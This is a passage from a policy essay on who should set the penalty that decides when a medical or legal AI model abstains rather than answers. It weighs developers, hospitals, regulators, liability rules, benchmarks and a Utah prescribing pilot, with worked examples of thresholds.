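| Hospital or law firm | What happens after an abstention; how busy the staff are | Staff time that answers save; claims from people harmed | Patients or clients, licensing authorities, owners |
| Professional body | Standards of practice; the usual results of mistakes | Work for members when the model abstains; the profession's reputation | Its members |
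| Regulator | Incidents across many companies, if it can demand reports | Blame for visible errors, but little for unseen delays | Legislators, courts and, indirectly, voters |
| User | Their own circumstances, values and alternatives | The consequences, if the user is also the patient or litigant | Nobody, unless they are acting for a patient or client |

### The case for each candidate

The developer is the obvious candidate because it runs the training. It can also collect errors from every customer, including disasters so rare that a single clinic might never see one. But these errors don't show the developer how bad a bleed is or who is on duty when the model abstains. NIST, the US standards agency, points out in *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its guide to managing AI risks, that developers often lack information about how customers may use their systems. Developers also have a commercial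 reason to prefer a low penalty, because customers notice at once when a model keeps saying "I don't know" but may never trace a patient's bleed to a wrong answer.

A hospital knows its own fallback, and patients can hold it responsible. NIST also leaves risk tolerance to an organisation's governing authorities. But the hospital pays for the pharmacist, while the patient suffers most of the harm from an error. In the warfarin example, the right λ was 28 with a pharmacist in the next room. If the hospital counts the full cost of the pharmacist's time but only a tenth of what happens to the patient, it will calculate a threshold of 84% and a λ of about 5. A hospital more worried about lawsuits than about its budget could set λ too high.

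Professional bodies can pool evidence that no single hospital has, and they already write standards of care. The American College of Emergency Physicians did something close to setting λ when it stated that most patients and providers would accept a miss rate of 1% to 2%, though many emergency clinicians wanted a much lower one. However, a pharmacists' association would have a financial interest in the penalty it chose, because the penalty would affect how many questions its members are paid to answer. In the bowel scan survey, patients wanted a higher penalty than professionals did, so a panel of only professionals could get the values wrong even if it had no financial interest.

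A regulator can consider people who are neither customers nor members, and it may be able to make companies report errors. But the public sees a death after a wrong answer and rarely hears about someone who gave up after the model abstained, so officials have a reason to set the penalty too high. They may also prefer to cap the error rate, which is easier to check than a cost ratio. As with the hospital's 10% limit, the same cap can imply a λ of 4 for one model and 1 for another, even when errors do equal harm. A regulator that wants errors treated consistently should therefore specify their costs and derive the threshold from them.

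The argument for letting the user set the penalty is autonomy. OpenAI gives this reason for wanting its models to follow instructions from developers and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. A patient deciding about their own biopsy has a strong claim to choose which mistake to risk. A doctor who asks the question has a weaker claim, because the patient bears the harm. Few users could state a penalty, which also weakens the case for letting them set it.

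### What developers publish

OpenAI (2025) ranks five outcomes in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI also asks for more caution when a mistake could cause serious physical or financial harm, but does not put numbers on the outcomes.

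Very different policies fit this ranking. Suppose abstaining scores 0, a confident right answer scores 1 and a hedged right answer scores 0.8. The model should abstain when its chance of being right is low, hedge when it is moderate and answer confidently when it is high. The table shows where the boundaries fall for two invented sets of penalties.

| Hedged wrong answer | Confident wrong answer | Abstain below | Answer confidently above |
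|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | 38% | 71% |
| −3 | −9 | 79% | 97% |

If the model has a 75% chance of being right about warfarin, it should state its answer confidently under the first set and say nothing under the second, though both policies are consistent with OpenAI's order.

The ranking belongs to a section that OpenAI labels a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the document. Developers who build on its models can override a guideline, and so can users, even implicitly. OpenAI writes that it trusts the market to punish developers who restrict their users too much. That may work for consumer apps, but patients rarely choose a hospital for its drug-information software. Under the same section, models should not express uncertainty as a percentage unless a user or developer asks for one, so a clinic that wants to apply its own threshold has to request the figures.

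This version of the Model Spec dates from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models. The notes do not mention the ranking.

Publishing a rule also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec. An automated grader judged that GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they do not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. Few of the prompts can have concerned abstention, so a developer who published a λ would need to test separately whether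 the model follows it.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on the risks of not helping. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and advice made overly cautious by fear of liability. It treats excessive caution as a risk as real as harm or dishonesty, and an unhelpful response as never automatically safe. These passages are mainly about refusing requests, and a model can be helpful while admitting that it doesn't know something, but they rule out treating every abstention as harmless.

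Like OpenAI, Anthropic does not say how large these costs are. It generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, but accepts that clear rules make the most sense when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. That is a reasonable argument for a fixed threshold in a drug-interaction service, even if the same model uses its own judgment elsewhere. Anthropic also writes that Claude is central to its commercial success, so its view of caution suits its business. The view may still be correct, but users have no figures to check it against.

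### Benchmarks also set penalties

Developers compete on benchmarks, so whoever writes the scoring rules also influences the penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test of factual knowledge that deducts a point for each wrong answer. In October 2026 its makers released a harder version, described on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. The main result, now called the Net Score, runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores 0 if it gives as many right answers as wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48.

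The Net Score implies a λ of 1, and therefore a confidence threshold of 50%, in every field, including health and law. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail can be useful in other work, such as coding new features. That is a good reason to vary the penalty by context. A 50% threshold is also hard to reconcile with never making up facts.

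Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests, and the penalty there is harder to see. The index does not include the Net Score. Artificial Analysis instead gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate", which is 1 minus the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right. If C is the share of questions the model gets right and H is its hallucination rate, we can work out the penalty at which one more answer neither raises nor lowers the index:

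λ = 1/(2(1 − C) − H).

A model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions has an H of 10/50, or 20%, so λ is 1.25. For a model with 65 right, 10 wrong and 25 abstentions, λ is about 2.4. The index therefore penalizes errors more heavily for more accurate models. Probably no one chose this on the basis of harm.

A rule can sound strict and still impose no penalty. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work on the same site, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination. A model that hands in nothing also gets no credit, so λ for the task as a whole is 0. The rule gives the model a reason to leave a doubtful citation out of an otherwise good document, but no reason to pass the whole task to a lawyer.

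### Official frameworks leave the ratio open

NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because acceptable risk depends on context and use. It says organisations should follow any rules in their sector and define a reasonable tolerance where there are none. NIST warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, and it recommends documenting the risk that remains so that users know what could go wrong. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising it.

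Another organisation therefore has to define risk tolerance. The US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC, 2023) recommended that federal agencies try out the framework and concluded that the government would need to define this tolerance. Its reasoning would apply to a public hospital that buys a medical model, but not necessarily to a private company that sells one.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI for emergency patient triage and for helping courts research the law. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers must state in the instructions for use what the accuracy is and how they measured it. Under Article 9, providers must reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither article specifies how many abstentions are worth one avoided error. A provider could report 95% accuracy without revealing whether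 the model answered every question or only the easy half. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The US Food and Drug Administration comes closer to using a cost ratio, because it weighs probable benefits against probable risks when it reviews medical devices. Since 2016 its guidance has invited, but not required, companies to submit studies of the risks patients would accept in return for a benefit. When the agency approved an obesity implant in 2015, it considered a survey it had sponsored, in which some patients were willing to accept the risks for the expected weight loss. A similar survey could ask patients how many delayed answers they would accept to avoid one false reassurance. But software that only supports a clinician can fall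 outside the agency's review if the clinician can check the basis for its recommendations, so the agency may never weigh the benefits and risks of many medical models.

### Liability can push the penalty too high

If developers had to compensate people for the harm their models cause, they would have a reason to investigate that harm and count it when choosing λ. Their investigations might produce some of the missing cost data. But a liable developer pays for all the harm from wrong answers and receives only part of the benefit from right ones.

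In the rural clinic at night, a correct answer is worth 100 units, an error costs 2,000 and abstaining costs 300, so the right λ is 4.25. Suppose the developer gets a tenth of the benefit, or 10 units per correct answer, and loses 30 units of business with each abstention. The table shows the best penalty for the developer, depending on how much of the harm from errors it has to pay for.

| Share of error costs the developer pays | Penalty λ | Threshold t |
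|---|---|---|
| 1% | below 0 | always answer |
| 10% | 4.25 | 81% |
| 50% | 24 | 96% |
| 100% | 49 | 98% |

A developer that bears almost no liability does best if the model answers everything. A developer that bears full liability prefers a penalty more than eleven times too high, and the clinic loses answers that would have helped its patients. The developer chooses the right penalty only if it bears the same share of each of the three costs.

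The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, illustrates the risk. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It is aimed at frontier AI in general, and courts might not treat a wrong answer to a doctor as an action against the patient. If they did, a developer could owe a great deal for a false reassurance about warfarin but would probably owe nothing for an "I don't know" that left the same patient untreated, since withholding an answer is hard to describe as an action.

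Lawmakers could correct this imbalance by making developers liable for unreasonable abstentions as well as errors, as doctors can be liable for failing to treat a patient. But it is hard to prove that an answer the model never gave would have prevented the harm. Lawmakers could also cap damages to lower the developer's share of error costs, though a cap would have the most effect on the rare disasters that account for much of the harm.

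A negligence rule looks more promising. The developer would pay damages only if it had set the penalty below a reasonable standard, so it would gain little by going far above that standard. Courts would need to know what penalty is reasonable, and a professional body or regulator could work that out better than a jury looking at one injured patient. If the standard stayed vague, developers would probably add a safety margin, and their models would again withhold too many answers.

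### Utah's staged pilot

Utah is testing a way to learn about errors before relaxing supervision. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), Nolla Health's AI system may now issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

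Each stage can supply a different part of the penalty calculation. While a physician approves every prescription, the pilot can measure how often the AI makes mistakes but not how much harm they cause, because the physician should stop them before they reach the patient. Once physicians review prescriptions after they are issued, some mistakes will reach patients, and the company can follow up on the results. The weekly samples can then show whether errors become more common as the patients or the model change.

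If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases, though, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes cause irritation or a few wasted weeks, but not for warfarin.

Rare errors will also be hard to find in the weekly samples. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week, the physician checks 20 of them, and one patient in 500 gets a harmful prescription. The physician would find a harmful prescription about once every 25 weeks, and about ten patients would have received one in that time. Checking the prescriptions the AI was least sure about would probably find problems sooner, and would provide evidence about borderline cases, which matter most for λ.

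A pilot like this could estimate the abstention cost as well, if the company recorded what happened to patients the AI declined to treat. Some would see a doctor the next day, and others might give up on getting care. A state could also base each decision to loosen oversight on the results, so that several serious errors among 100 patients would not lead to the same next step as none.

### Dividing the decision

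Different parties can make the judgments in the formula for λ. For a drug-information service, a regulator or professional body could consult patients and then decide how bad a false reassurance is compared with the benefit of a correct answer. The hospital would add its abstention cost. The developer would supply evidence on how often errors occur and lead to harm, and make sure the model or the software around it follows the resulting threshold. A patient asking about their own treatment could adjust the threshold after seeing how the change would affect the number of missed answers and errors.

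The regulator can fix the harm scale nationally and leave the fallback to each clinic. This avoids a problem with setting one minimum penalty for everyone, which may seem simpler. In the warfarin example, a minimum of 13 would suit the clinic that can phone a pharmacist, but in the rural clinic at night it would block useful answers with an 81% to 93% chance of being right.

A clinic could cheat under this arrangement by overstating the cost of abstentions. If it claimed a cost of 300 when the real cost was 50, it could lower its penalty from 13 to 4.25 and save the pharmacist's time. An inspector could check the claim against records of how long doctors waited after an abstention and how often they got an answer. A clinic too small to keep such records could use a figure for similar clinics.

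When people use a general chatbot directly rather than through a hospital, the developer would still set the default penalty. The developer could base it on the public harm scale and on what a user would realistically do if the chatbot abstained, such as searching the web if they have no doctor.

### What to publish with the number

A λ of 13 means little to someone who doesn't know where it came from. Whoever sets a penalty should publish the costs and fallback they assumed, the sources and range of those costs, and a date for reviewing the decision. Here is an invented example for a hospital's drug-information service.

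| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Penalty and threshold | λ = 13; answer above 92.9% |
| Costs assumed | Correct answer worth 100; false reassurance costs 2,000; abstention costs 50 |
| Sources | Harm: national panel of pharmacists and patients. Abstention: four weeks of hospital phone records |
| Range | A false reassurance may cost 1,000 to 4,000, which gives a λ of 6.3 to 26 |
| Fallback | Hospital pharmacist by phone, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
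| Measured behaviour | Share of questions answered, and share of those answers that were wrong, on the hospital's own questions |
| Review | In six months, or earlier if the model or the pharmacist's hours change |

The range is as important as the central figure because it shows that the threshold could reasonably lie anywhere from 86% to 96%, and that the uncertainty comes from the cost of errors. The entry should also include the model's measured behaviour, because training often fails to make a model as cautious as the penalty implies it should be.

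Companies may resist publishing such a table, since a lawyer for an injured patient could cite it as proof that the company had planned for errors. Lawmakers could reduce this deterrent by giving some legal protection to companies that disclose their assumptions and keep to them. A company that publishes nothing has still accepted some rate of error, but its customers cannot tell what that rate is.

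Publishing the separate costs also lets other people correct the penalty when it does not fit their situation. A doctor on the night shift can see that the figure of 13 depends on a pharmacist being on duty. The pharmacist goes home at six, so the hospital can set its software to use a lower threshold until the pharmacist returns.
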